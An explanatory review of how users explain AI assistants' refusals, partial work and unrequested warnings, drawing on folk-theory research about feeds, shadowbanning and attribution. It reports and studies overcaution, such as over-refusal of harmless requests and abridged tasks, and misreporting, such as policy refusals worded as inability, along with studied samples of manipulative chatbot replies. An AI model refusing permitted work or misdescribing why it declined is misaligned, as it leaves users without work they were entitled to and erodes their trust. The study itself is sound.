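# What users believe when an AI assistant does not do as asked

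## What a folk theory is, and why an assistant may not do as asked

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer requests written in ordinary language. Companies build them around large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of writing to generate text piece by piece. An assistant usually does roughly what the user wanted, but sometimes it declines, stops partway, answers a different question or adds a warning the user didn't ask for. When this happens, it often gives little or no reason.

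Users come up with their own explanations when an assistant does not do as asked. Some decide that the assistant is lazy, or that the company has secretly made the model weaker to save money (users call this "nerfing"). Some suspect a political or commercial agenda. Others object to paternalism, which means limiting what people can do or learn for their own good, without their consent. These explanations are attributions, or judgments about who or what caused an event and whether anyone intended it. Attributions can affect what people then ask for. Someone who takes a refusal as a lecture from the company has a reason to demand a different policy, unlike someone who blames a glitch.

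### Folk theories and mental models

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, define a folk theory as an informal explanation that people use to make sense of a system whose workings they cannot see. It may include beliefs about the makers' motives. The term does not imply that the person is uneducated or that the explanation is false. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that an engineer can hold an informal account alongside a technical one. Lin also finds some truth in each of the popular ideas he examines, such as the idea that a language model is "just autocomplete". People go wrong when they treat one real feature as a complete explanation.

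A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is a person's picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what the system will do next. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can work without knowing the thermodynamics of cooling. The test of a mental model is whether the person's predictions come true, which researchers can measure. Folk theories also include beliefs about what a system's builders want, such as the belief that a platform's goals conflict with the user's own.

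A user may believe that an assistant will stop early if asked for more than ten pages. This belief is part of a mental model, and the user could test it with a few trials. The same user may also believe that the assistant stops early because the company is saving on computing costs. This second belief is a folk theory about motive, and those trials would not test it. The user can hold it for years because the first belief keeps making good predictions.

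Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, that the field often uses the two terms interchangeably, which makes studies hard to compare. The distinction is worth keeping for beliefs about assistants because so many of users' complaints concern motive.

Researchers study folk theories partly because people act on them. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) quotes French and Hancock's definition of a folk theory as an intuitive causal explanation that guides a person's thoughts, beliefs and actions with a system. Popowski and colleagues note that researchers who collect folk theories usually care more about what the theories reveal about users' perceptions than about whether they are correct. But *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) treats folk theories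 as a way to find users' mistakes so that designers can step in before those mistakes do damage. In an example from Sanchez and colleagues, a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding assistant cannot read files on a project's "ignore" list may end up sending confidential data to an outside company.

Unlike most earlier software, chatbots talk to their users. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, guessed at the technical design and also credited the model with intentions and social motives. These guesses affected whom they held responsible.

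### Deviations and refusals

A deviation is any response that departs from what the user asked for. It takes several forms:

- A refusal declines all or part of a request. When the request was in fact harmless, this is an over-refusal.
- Partial work delivers less than the user asked for, such as a summary of three chapters out of ten, whether or not the assistant admits it.
- Substitution delivers something else, for example an outline in place of an essay.
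- Unwanted advice adds warnings, moral comment or referrals to a professional, sometimes on top of a complete answer.
- A change between versions means that a request which used to get one kind of response now gets another.

The last of these is a deviation from what the user has come to expect, and the new response may fit the literal request as well as the old one. The forms also overlap. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) count a response as a refusal even if it declines only part of an instruction, so their definition includes partial work with an apology.

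Their paper sorts refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Cannot" refusals come from a limit on what the system can do. It may lack the right channel (a text-only model cannot draw), the skill, or the information, as when someone asks it to fix a program without supplying the code. The request may also make no sense. "Should not" refusals come from a rule or judgment about what the system ought to do. The grounds include law, privacy, dangerous information, sexual or violent content, and a developer's instruction that rules out the request.

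Inability and policy refusal can overlap, and von Recum and colleagues gave up on making their categories mutually exclusive. If a user asks a text-only model for an obscene picture, for example, both apply. Everyday wording blurs the distinction further. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, recommends opening one reply with "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and rates an alternative that begins "Sorry, I won't" as worse because it may sound judgmental. The preferred wording is more polite, but it presents a policy refusal as an inability, and a user who knows that the model can write such a scene may reasonably feel that the reply is not entirely frank.

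Declining is sometimes the right response, and for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Saying No*, drew up a taxonomy of noncompliance with five kinds of request:

- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs;
- unsupported requests, which go beyond what the system can handle;
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer;
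- humanizing requests, which treat the model as if it were a person;
- unsafe requests.

They wrote 1,000 test prompts on this plan and found that models of the time often complied when they should not have. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrongly complied with as many as 30% of requests in some of the less studied categories. Further training the whole model on examples of proper noncompliance could make it refuse harmless requests and weaken its general abilities. Training only a small set of added parameters struck a better balance. So an over-refusal can be a side effect of teaching a model to admit its limits, even if nobody decided to restrict the harmless request.

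### The layers behind a response

Users interact with a product that contains a model, and a deviation can start in any part of that product. Seven sources of deviation matter most for the beliefs users form.

1. Training gives the model its habits, including what it tends to refuse and how long its answers usually run.
2. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or a developer gives the model before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight.
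3. A separate content filter is software outside the model that checks requests or replies and can block, cut or replace them.
4. A safety router is software that passes some messages to a different, more cautious model.
5. An effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.
6. A software fault is an unintended error somewhere in this machinery.
7. Ordinary randomness comes in because the software picks each next piece of text partly by chance, so that identical requests can get different replies.

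Intent is hardest to infer when the cause is training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the company's models do not fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, it can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. A model may also do the right thing in training for the wrong reasons, then misbehave in a new situation. A model can therefore have a deeply ingrained habit that nobody intended.

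Users often believe that refusals come from restrictions the company has added to a model that would otherwise comply. For some products that is partly right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics, is the usual example, but accounts of it conflict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the model and ran it without the company's surrounding software. Lin describes censorship both in filters and in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Lin's account seems more likely, because independent groups retrained the model or edited its weights to remove the refusals, which would have been pointless if filters had caused them all. They could do this only because DeepSeek published the weights. With a closed model, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a refusal comes from training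 or from a filter.

Routers and effort settings are easier to document after the fact. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that sends conversations with signs of acute distress to a chosen model, and a separate rule that moves paying users to a smaller model once they reach a usage limit. The notes also record that a January 2026 update cut one ChatGPT model's reasoning time, deliberately on two settings and by mistake on a third. Users on all three settings would have noticed the same change, a model that thought for less time than before.

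Randomness is probably the cause people underrate most. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful prompts, running each one 20 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance draws, and the temperature, which controls how far the model strays from the most likely wording. For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision about whether to comply varied across the 20 runs. When a second automated judge scored the responses, the figure was about 27%. These were harmful requests to a small model, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for ordinary office work with a leading assistant, but the result does show that a single refusal or success is weak evidence of a rule.

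### One reply with seven possible causes

In a hypothetical case, a woman uploads a scan of her grandfather's wartime diary, thirty handwritten pages, and asks an assistant to transcribe all of it. The assistant transcribes the first ten pages, then apologizes and says it can't provide the rest. Any of the seven layers could have caused this.

| Layer | How it could lead to ten pages and an apology |
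|---|---|
| Training | The model saw few very long answers in training and tends to wrap up early. |
| System prompt | An instruction that she cannot see tells the model to keep replies short. |
| Content filter | Page eleven describes a killing, and the filter cuts the reply there and inserts a stock apology. |
| Safety router | The diary mentions suicide, so the router passes the job to a more cautious model, which stops at that passage. |
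| Effort setting | On a low setting the model does not plan for the full length and closes after a third. |
| Software fault | The upload tool passed on only ten pages, and the model apologises for text it never received. |
| Randomness | A closing sentence happened to come up after page ten, and on another run the transcript would have continued. |

She cannot tell from her screen which of these explanations is right. If she sends the request again and gets all thirty pages, randomness looks likely, but the company may also have fixed a fault in the meantime, or the router may have sent the request to a different model. If she uploads page eleven alone and the assistant declines, a filter or a cautious model becomes more plausible, though she still cannot say which, or whether the main model has learned to avoid such passages. Most people will not run even these two tests for a diary.

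Published rules help answer a different question, whether the company wanted this result. The *Model Spec* covers a similar case, a file too long to return in one message. The assistant should mention the limit, do the first part and offer to continue. OpenAI lists both refusing the task and abridging it as violations, and also instructs the assistant to take on laborious work "without complaint or hesitation". By that standard, the diary reply is a failure if length was the reason for it, but it might be intended behaviour if the reason was the content of page eleven. She does not know which reason applied.

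Knowing the vocabulary does not help a user much more. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material on the use of AI in the war in Gaza and getting a refusal that cited "blocked content". She used the taxonomy of von Recum and colleagues to classify the refusal under three "should not" headings: a developer's instruction, hazardous information and graphic material. Three other assistants gave her the summaries, which suggests that the task was possible. Her reading may well be right, but software might also return the word "blocked" when a website refuses automated access. That would make it a "cannot" refusal that did not reflect any view of the war.

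### Obedience and discretion

Arguments about what assistants ought to do range between obedience and discretion. Obedience means doing what the user asks, regardless of the assistant's own assessment of the request. Discretion is the freedom to judge a request and to decline, alter or question it.

Real products fall somewhere in between. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Fixed rules that no one can override in conversation come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of the developer who built the application, those of the user, and finally defaults that context can change without an explicit instruction. The model should honour a user's request unless it conflicts with something ranked higher. OpenAI argues against training models to decide for themselves which instructions serve society, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everybody.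 Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI already settles quite a few of these questions when it writes the top-ranked rules.

Under this scheme, an assistant that refuses a user's request is often obeying someone else. If it refuses because a higher rule forbids the request, it has used little or no discretion, but to the user this looks the same as a refusal based on the assistant's own judgment. People who want assistants to "just do as they are told" still have to say whose instructions an assistant should follow when the company and the user disagree.

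Obedience also requires some judgment. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. The assistant followed the words, but it would have served the user better by using a little discretion about what they meant.

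## What studies of social media feeds found about users' theories

Most of what researchers know about folk theories of software comes from studies of social media feeds, the streams of posts on Facebook, Twitter (now X), TikTok and similar platforms. A ranking algorithm chooses which posts each user sees and in what order. The companies disclose little about how the ranking works, so users have to guess. Researchers have been collecting these guesses since about 2015.

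### Users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the American population in gender, age, race and income. The researchers asked whether a public post by a hypothetical friend, Sarah, would appear in the participant's feed. Twenty-five were sure that it would, because they did not know that Facebook left anything out. When they missed a post, they assumed that they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

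The researchers then showed each participant every post by their friends next to the posts that Facebook had displayed. Eleven of the 25 found that they had been wrong about people they knew. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself. The paper's title comes from a woman who had never seen a friend's posts and took this to mean that the two weren't close.

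These users had already explained the missing posts in terms of only themselves and their friends, because they did not know that software could be responsible. People can attribute an event only to causes they know about. The same is true of people who use AI assistants, and few of them have heard of safety routers or effort settings.

The figure of 25 in 40 is probably not a good estimate for Facebook users in general, even at the time. Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, contrasts it with a survey by Rader and Gray in which 75% of 464 respondents did not think they saw everything their friends posted, and only 8% thought they did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a person can suspect that posts are missing without any idea that a filter exists.

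Eslami and colleagues found no noticeable difference between aware and unaware participants in years of membership or number of friends, but the groups differed in how actively they used the site. All 15 aware participants had tried to adjust their feed through Facebook's settings. All seven participants who managed a page or group were aware, and they had access to statistics on how many people each post reached. The sample is small, so the pattern is only suggestive, and the curiosity that led people to the settings may also have led them to suspect a filter.

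### What users thought the filter was doing

A second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016), listed ten folk theories that 40 Facebook users gave to explain the filter. A Quartz report, *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*, gives all ten with quotations. The most practical was the Personal Engagement Theory, which holds that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Under the Global Popularity Theory, posts with many likes and comments spread further. Under the Format Theory, plain text reaches more people than photos or video. Some participants thought the filter worked entirely by chance, and others held the Eye of Providence Theory, in which Facebook was all-seeing and ultimately unknowable.

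The researchers also asked participants how they would change what appeared in their feeds. Of the ten theories that participants used to explain their feeds, they used only two to suggest changes, personal engagement and the Control Panel Theory, which holds that the user's own settings shape the feed. Eight participants couldn't think of any way to change what they saw.

People asked in interviews like these to explain a mechanism will usually produce a theory. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) looked instead at what users wrote unprompted. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one sorted by an algorithm. The report was wrong, and Twitter added only some small features to promote relevant tweets, but users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The researchers collected 102,827 English-language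 tweets, sorted 10,050 of them by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

Of the hand-sorted tweets, 68% were negative and only 77 were positive. About 23%, or 2,321 tweets, expressed a theory of what the algorithm would do, and most of these theories were vague. In 778 tweets, users described the algorithm as an unspecified outside force, and in 713 they described it only as the opposite of a chronological timeline. Fewer than a third of the theories named anything the algorithm might select for, such as popularity, relevance to the user or Twitter's own priorities.

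Only 126 of roughly 8,300 hand-sorted reactions called the change a way for Twitter to earn more money. People mostly wrote about what they stood to lose, such as live commentary on sports and breaking news, or about Twitter turning into Facebook. A tweet then held only 140 characters, so many users may have left out suspicions they had. Still, the result suggests that users can be angry about a change without having a theory about profit.

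DeVito and colleagues also found that specific theories tended to go with specific complaints. They acknowledge that the complaint may shape the theory, rather than the reverse. Someone who values live news and dislikes the change may adopt whatever theory of the algorithm makes the objection sound reasonable. Counting tweets can't show which comes first. The same uncertainty applies to users who explain a chatbot's refusal by the company's politics, since they may have disliked the company already.

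Protest hashtags attract unhappy people, so a survey of the general public is a useful check. In *Folk theories of algorithms* (2020), Ytre-Arne and Moe analysed written answers from a representative 2019 survey of Norwegians about the good and bad effects of algorithms. They identified five theories: that algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible and exploitative. Only "practical" is favourable. Only "exploitative" plainly concerns motive, while "confining" and "reductive" describe effects on people, whatever the algorithm's owner intends.

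Burrell and colleagues (2019) studied tweets that mentioned "Twitter's algorithm" and found largely separate complaints about unfairness and control. Users who complained of unfairness believed that Twitter gave some groups attention at the expense of others. The complaints about control came from users who felt that the algorithm controlled them or who wanted to control it. An algorithm that treated all groups equally would address the complaints about unfairness but not those about control.

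### From surprise to changed habits

Taken together, the studies suggest that users build a theory in five steps: they are surprised, look for a cause, borrow ideas from other users, test the theory informally and change their behaviour. No single study followed people through all five steps, and some people skip steps or start again when the platform changes.

The surprise usually comes when the software seems to get something wrong. Bucher searched Twitter for nine months for remarks about Facebook's algorithm and interviewed 25 of the people who had posted them. She uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for the ways people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function. Her participants often discovered what they thought the algorithm should do only when it failed to do it. Kayla, a 23-year-old student, had shopped for a baby shower gift and used dating apps.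 Facebook then offered her both pregnancy apps and dating sites, and she tweeted that it seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Lena, who had moved from rural Texas to New York and voted for the Democrats, was annoyed to get conservative news and suggestions to contact her ex-boyfriend. Bucher's sample was bound to include many surprises, because her search terms included "weird" and "creepy" and because people whose feeds gave them no trouble had little reason to tweet about them.

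Users then look for a cause, usually by making some comparison. Twelve of the 15 aware participants in the 2015 Facebook interviews had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. One had about 900 friends and felt that she saw only 30 of them. Seven reasoned that there was so much material that something had to be filtering it. Both are sensible ways to find out that a filter exists, but they reveal little about how it chooses, so people begin to guess.

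Users get many of their guesses from other users. In *Theorizing "Stories About Algorithms" as a Mechanism in the Formation and Maintenance of Algorithmic Imaginaries*, Schellewald (2022) argues from his research on TikTok that the stories users tell about the algorithm are crucial to how people form and maintain their ideas about it. The stories prompt people to think again about a process they can't see. Sharing guesses helps because thousands of users together see far more of a platform's behaviour than one person can. But a dramatic story is more likely to be repeated than a dull one, and the person who hears it rarely learns how many others tried the same thing and noticed nothing.

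Some people then test their theory informally. One participant in the 2015 interviews purposely stopped interacting with certain friends to see fewer of their posts, and described this as "manipulating the system". Others commented on their own posts to push them into more feeds. These tests rarely include a comparison, so other explanations remain possible. If a friend's posts disappear after the user ignores them for a week, the friend may also have posted less that week. Eslami and colleagues point out that these interfaces seldom give users clear enough feedback to tell what effect their actions had.

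People change their habits because of what they believe about the feed. When the researchers wrote to their participants two to six months later, 30 replied, and 83% of them reported that they now used Facebook differently. Twenty-one were trying to influence what they saw, mostly through the settings or by being more careful about what they "liked". One had left Facebook because she felt she was "being lied to". These are self-reports from people who had earlier spent up to three hours in a laboratory session about the feed, so they probably overstate how much a passing suspicion would change someone's behaviour. The paper also cites earlier cases outside the laboratory. Some teenagers added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook favoured commercial words. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby photos, but the photos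 filled the feed because they were popular.

A wrong theory has more serious consequences for some users. DeVito (2021), writing about LGBTQ+ users, describes a woman who had to decide what to post without knowing who would see it. A mistake could bring anything from embarrassment to physical threats. She relied on her folk theory because the platform gave her no better information.

### Shadowbanning

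The closest precedent for suspicions about AI assistants is the belief in shadowbanning, the idea that a platform secretly hides a person's posts. The user gets a worse result than usual and no notice of a penalty, and the company denies that it has done anything.

The belief that one has been shadowbanned combines an observation with an explanation. Users may have statistics showing that far fewer people saw their last ten posts, but those statistics cannot confirm that the platform is hiding them because of who they are or what they said. Much of the argument over shadowbanning comes from treating the two as one claim. Users offer proof of the drop in views as proof of the explanation, and companies deny the explanation in words that seem to deny the drop.

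Users often think identity affects what a feed shows. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users. Participants believed that the app's algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised groups, including people of certain races, body sizes and political commitments. The researchers named this belief the Identity Strainer Theory. They found people acting on it, for example by deliberately engaging with creators they thought the algorithm was suppressing. The interviews show what participants believed, but not whether the algorithm actually suppressed this content.

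TikTok admitted in December 2019 that its moderators had limited the reach of videos by disabled people and others they considered likely targets of bullying. The company described this as a misguided attempt to protect them. A disabled user who had suspected TikTok of secretly limiting the reach of disabled people's videos would have been right, though possibly wrong about the motive if she put it down to hostility.

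Cotter's *"Shadowbanning Is Not a Thing"* (2021) is about what happens when a company denies what users believe about its algorithm. Cotter interviewed Instagram influencers, who earn money from their following and watch their statistics closely. She argues that outsiders treat the platform as the authority on its algorithm because only the platform can inspect it. When the platform says that shadowbanning does not exist, users who have noticed a real change in their reach begin to doubt what they saw, and other people take them less seriously. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting", and it leaves the company in a strong position even if the users' observations are sound.

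A denial can also be accurate but misleading. In a 2018 blog post, Twitter said that it did not shadowban, which it defined as making posts undiscoverable to everyone except their author without the author's knowledge. It also said that it gave a lower ranking to tweets from people it considered bad-faith actors. A user whose tweets were ranked lower might lose most of her audience without being shadowbanned by Twitter's definition.

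Reach can fall for many reasons other than a penalty, which weakens the users' explanation. Every ranked feed hides most posts from most people. Followers lose interest, competitors post more, companies change the ranking for everybody, and software fails. In mid-2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, TikTok users saw the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter displayed with zero views and concluded that the company was suppressing it. TikTok said that a fault had affected the displayed count. One of the 2015 Facebook participants was relieved to learn about ordinary filtering. She felt less snubbed when a post got little response, because she knew that many of her friends had probably never seen it.

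Nobody outside the companies can say what share of shadowbanning reports had such innocent causes. Cotter's argument is a good reason not to accept a platform's denial as final, but it does not show that any particular report is correct. Users' evidence is usually enough to show that something changed, but not why. The platform could settle the question from its records, but it has an interest in the answer.

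### When a theory predicts well

The studies described so far collected people's theories without measuring how well the theories worked. Popowski and colleagues measured this in the 2026 experiment mentioned in the previous section. They proposed that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions.

- The algorithm must be *available*, meaning that it relies on something that readily comes to mind. Likes qualify, and the number of commas in a post does not.
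- It must be *compact*, so that a person can grasp it as one idea. "Newest first" is compact. A formula that mixes views, insults and factual tone is not.
- It must be *aligned*, which here means only that the algorithm and the person apply the idea in the same way. If the software often misjudges which posts are caring, knowing that it ranks by "caring" is of little use.

The researchers built 25 ranking algorithms that met or failed these conditions in different combinations, and assigned about 50 of the 1,250 participants to each. Participants first looked at a feed of political posts that their algorithm had ranked, with no explanation of how it worked. They then practised on pairs of new posts, guessing which one the algorithm would place higher and learning each time whether they were right. The final round was the same task without feedback. Random guesses would be right 50% of the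 time.

Participants were right 85% of the time when the algorithm met all three conditions, and 54% of the time when it failed one or more. Even for the hardest algorithm that met all three, they were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest algorithm that did not. Technical complexity mattered little. Participants did well when a large language model ranked posts by writing quality, and badly when the algorithm simply counted words like "I" and "me".

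Participants' mistakes help explain where folk theories come from. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar measures, 44% believed that it used them. These numbers appear on every post, and people have heard that feeds depend on them, so people think of them first. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

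Participants could score well with a wrong theory. One placed the shorter post higher and scored 87%, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm used the count of first-person pronouns came close to a perfect score by ranking posts of a certain age lower, because age and pronoun count happened to be correlated in this set of posts. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a theory that bore little or no relation to the real rule. An informal test can therefore seem to confirm a false theory, and the person has no way of noticing until the coincidence no longer holds.

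When a simple theory failed in practice, more than 50 participants added factors to it. One started with the time of posting, got a few answers wrong, and added likes and replies, then politics. Such theories are nearly impossible to refute because they rarely specify how the factors combine, and some combination will fit almost any result. Popowski and colleagues think this explains why people often hold several theories of a feed at once and pick whichever one fits the latest surprise.

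The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, used only political posts and kept each algorithm fixed, whereas real platforms change their algorithms and tailor them to each user. It also tested only predictions, not beliefs about a company's motives, which people have no chance to practise judging in everyday life.

### What differs for an assistant

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) used Bucher's concept of the algorithmic imaginary to study 368,359 tweets about ChatGPT from early 2023. But an assistant differs from a feed in ways that affect nearly every step in how people form theories about it.

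People make explicit requests of an assistant, but they don't ask a feed for a particular friend's post, which is why 25 people in Illinois could use Facebook for years without noticing that posts were missing. Someone who asks an assistant for thirty pages will notice at once if it writes ten, and can check the request on the screen. There is also no friend to blame, so the user is likely to suspect their own wording, the model or the company. A user who thinks the wording was clear is left with the model and the company.

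A missing post comes with no explanation, but an assistant's refusal usually contains one, or at least an apology that sounds like one. Users looking for a cause therefore start with an answer in fluent first-person prose and have to decide whether to believe it. Feed users could only read a company's general statements about its ranking, which did not address the missing post.

Finally, an assistant answers one person at a time. Most of the Facebook users who discovered the filter did so by comparing how much they saw from different friends. A user of an assistant has no such comparison. She can ask other people what they got, but their requests will be worded differently, and their screenshots may leave out the earlier conversation and cannot show a hidden system prompt. Unlike a feed user, she can repeat a request within seconds, but the result can mislead her because the same request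 can be refused on one run and answered on the next by chance, as the small-model experiment in the previous section showed. A user who rewords a refused request and succeeds will naturally credit the new wording.

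## Whether users blame the model, the company or themselves

A user who gets an odd reply from an assistant can blame the model, the company that built it, or herself for wording the request badly. Which one she blames depends partly on whether she thinks anyone intended the reply.

### How people decide who meant something

Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Its founder, Fritz Heider, distinguished in 1958 between causes inside the person who acts, such as ability or character, and causes in the situation. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people tell these apart by making three comparisons. Applied to an assistant that refuses to summarise a news article, they are:

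- *Consistency.* Does the assistant refuse every time? If it refuses once and complies on the next try, chance or some passing circumstance is the likely cause.
- *Distinctiveness.* Does it refuse other articles too? If it refuses only this one, something in the article probably matters.
- *Consensus.* Do other assistants refuse the same article? If they all comply, the cause more likely lies in this assistant.

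After Copilot refused her request, El Touny made the consensus comparison by trying the same request on three other assistants. Most users have only one failed request to judge from.

Even after making all three comparisons, a user couldn't tell whether to blame the model or the company. Kelley had people in mind, and when the evidence points to a person's character, the search for a cause can usually stop there. But an assistant gets its habits from a company's training. Proof that this assistant always refuses this kind of article is equally consistent with the company having wanted the refusal or never having noticed it.

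The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several ways of predicting what a thing will do, including the *design stance* and the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. This lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and expects it to act sensibly on them. In Dennett's example, a person playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it wants to win and can see the threats on the board. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the intentional stance is a practical strategy and assumes nothing about what the thing is like inside. If a reply breaks off early, a user taking the design stance might suspect a length limit, while one taking the intentional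 stance might think the assistant couldn't be bothered to finish.

Most users don't know enough about how an assistant is designed to take the design stance. When a reply makes no sense, they are left with the intentional stance, which anyone who has dealt with other people can take.

Conversation also encourages users to treat an assistant like a person. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers without deciding to. In one experiment, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on this research to explain why students respond well when a chatbot admits and corrects a mistake. The computers in the early experiments were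 crude compared with a modern chatbot. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, a few natural-sounding replies in a chat window can be enough to increase an AI's effect on people.

People can follow social rules with an assistant without believing it is a person. A user can feel snubbed by a refusal while knowing that nobody snubbed her, so her irritation alone is poor evidence of what she thinks the assistant is.

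### An error or an act

What people know about the technology seems to affect which stance they take. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after having them use ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, and encounter its "nonsensical hallucinations", unpredictable replies that made no sense as answers to the request. Participants who had a computer science background or regularly used language models interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices saw the model behaving autonomously. The experience also changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from soothing and polite to either an unfamiliar "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humankind.

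Both interpretations place the cause in the machine, either as a faulty product or as something acting for itself. Neither involves a decision by OpenAI, perhaps because a company has no obvious motive for making its product talk nonsense. A refusal is coherent and concerns a particular topic, so a user can more easily imagine that somebody wanted it. Experience may also help less with refusals. It keeps people from thinking the model has a will of its own, but an experienced user who treats every strange reply as an error will miss those caused by a deliberate rule.

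*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) reports focus groups in which laypeople built theories about chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what its characteristics are, and what users should expect from it. Each kind of theory can lead to a judgment about who is responsible when a chatbot does not do as asked. For instance, someone who pictures a chatbot as a search engine may conclude that somebody has removed a missing answer, while someone who thinks of it as a junior assistant may suspect it of being lazy.

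False beliefs about what a tool can do are especially likely to have this effect, because they make an inability look like unwillingness. A user who believes that the assistant can open a link, and is told that it can't, has some reason to think that it is making excuses. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) catalogued such beliefs in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, starting from a workshop with about 45 software engineering researchers. They then looked for these beliefs in 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot in those conversations could not open web pages, run code or accept uploaded files, but some users' requests suggested that they expected web access and code execution.

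In another anecdote from the catalogue, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask about progress, but nothing had been running. The catalogue also cites a study in which students were "alarmed" to find that resubmitting the same prompt could produce a different program. People who expect identical answers to identical requests need a reason for the difference, and a secret change by the company comes easily to mind.

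The chat logs do not record whom these users blamed. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that they inferred the misconceptions, and that a user who pastes in a link may only be testing what the chatbot can do. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so an expectation that was wrong in 2023 may be right today, depending on the product and subscription.

Users' beliefs are also hard to infer from their choice of words. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, Americans and Indians lacked a clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information and instead used words for human activities, such as "thinking". Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* acknowledged that the model had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. A user who complains that the assistant "didn't want to" do something may just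 lack a better verb.

### Whom users hold responsible

When asked directly, users blame the makers more than anyone else. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who said it had given them deceptive responses. Just over half held its designers or creators responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself, and 10% users. Deception was a broad category in this survey. The most common kind, which 54% of participants reported, was an oversimplified answer, and that is closer to partial work than to lying.

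People who said they got deceptive answers very often were more likely to blame the designers, while those who rarely got them tended to blame the company. Some users separate the two, even though the designers work for the company. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, distinguished between "the code", "the programmer" and "the company stakeholder" when they discussed who was responsible for an error.

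Whom users blame also depends on the kind of failure. *The Siren Song of LLMs* asked 34 people to compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it produced a list of academic references, some of which participants suspected it had made up, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. A fake reference looks more like a malfunction than a fake licence does, which looks like somebody's decision. In a scenario about excessive flattery, six participants held the user responsible, and one of them said users "just blindly trust" the model.

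Participants were also more inclined to think a reply was designed to get in their way when it inconvenienced them. In one scenario, the chatbot gave a very long explanation of a simple programming error, and 19 of the 34 participants recognised the reply as manipulative, often because it wasted their time. If this holds outside the study, users would be suspicious of a refusal or a half-finished job simply because it was annoying. But the researchers had asked participants to look for manipulation, and someone using a chatbot at work has not been asked to do that.

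The samples are too small for the exact counts to mean much. The 34 participants were mostly young and not a random sample, but even in a random sample, a result of 22 in 34 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 48% to 79%. The difference between 13 and 11 could easily be chance. Interviews are good for discovering which explanations people give and how they reason. The survey by Zhan and colleagues is a better guide to how common each explanation is, although it covers only people who already felt deceived, most of whom used ChatGPT about once a week.

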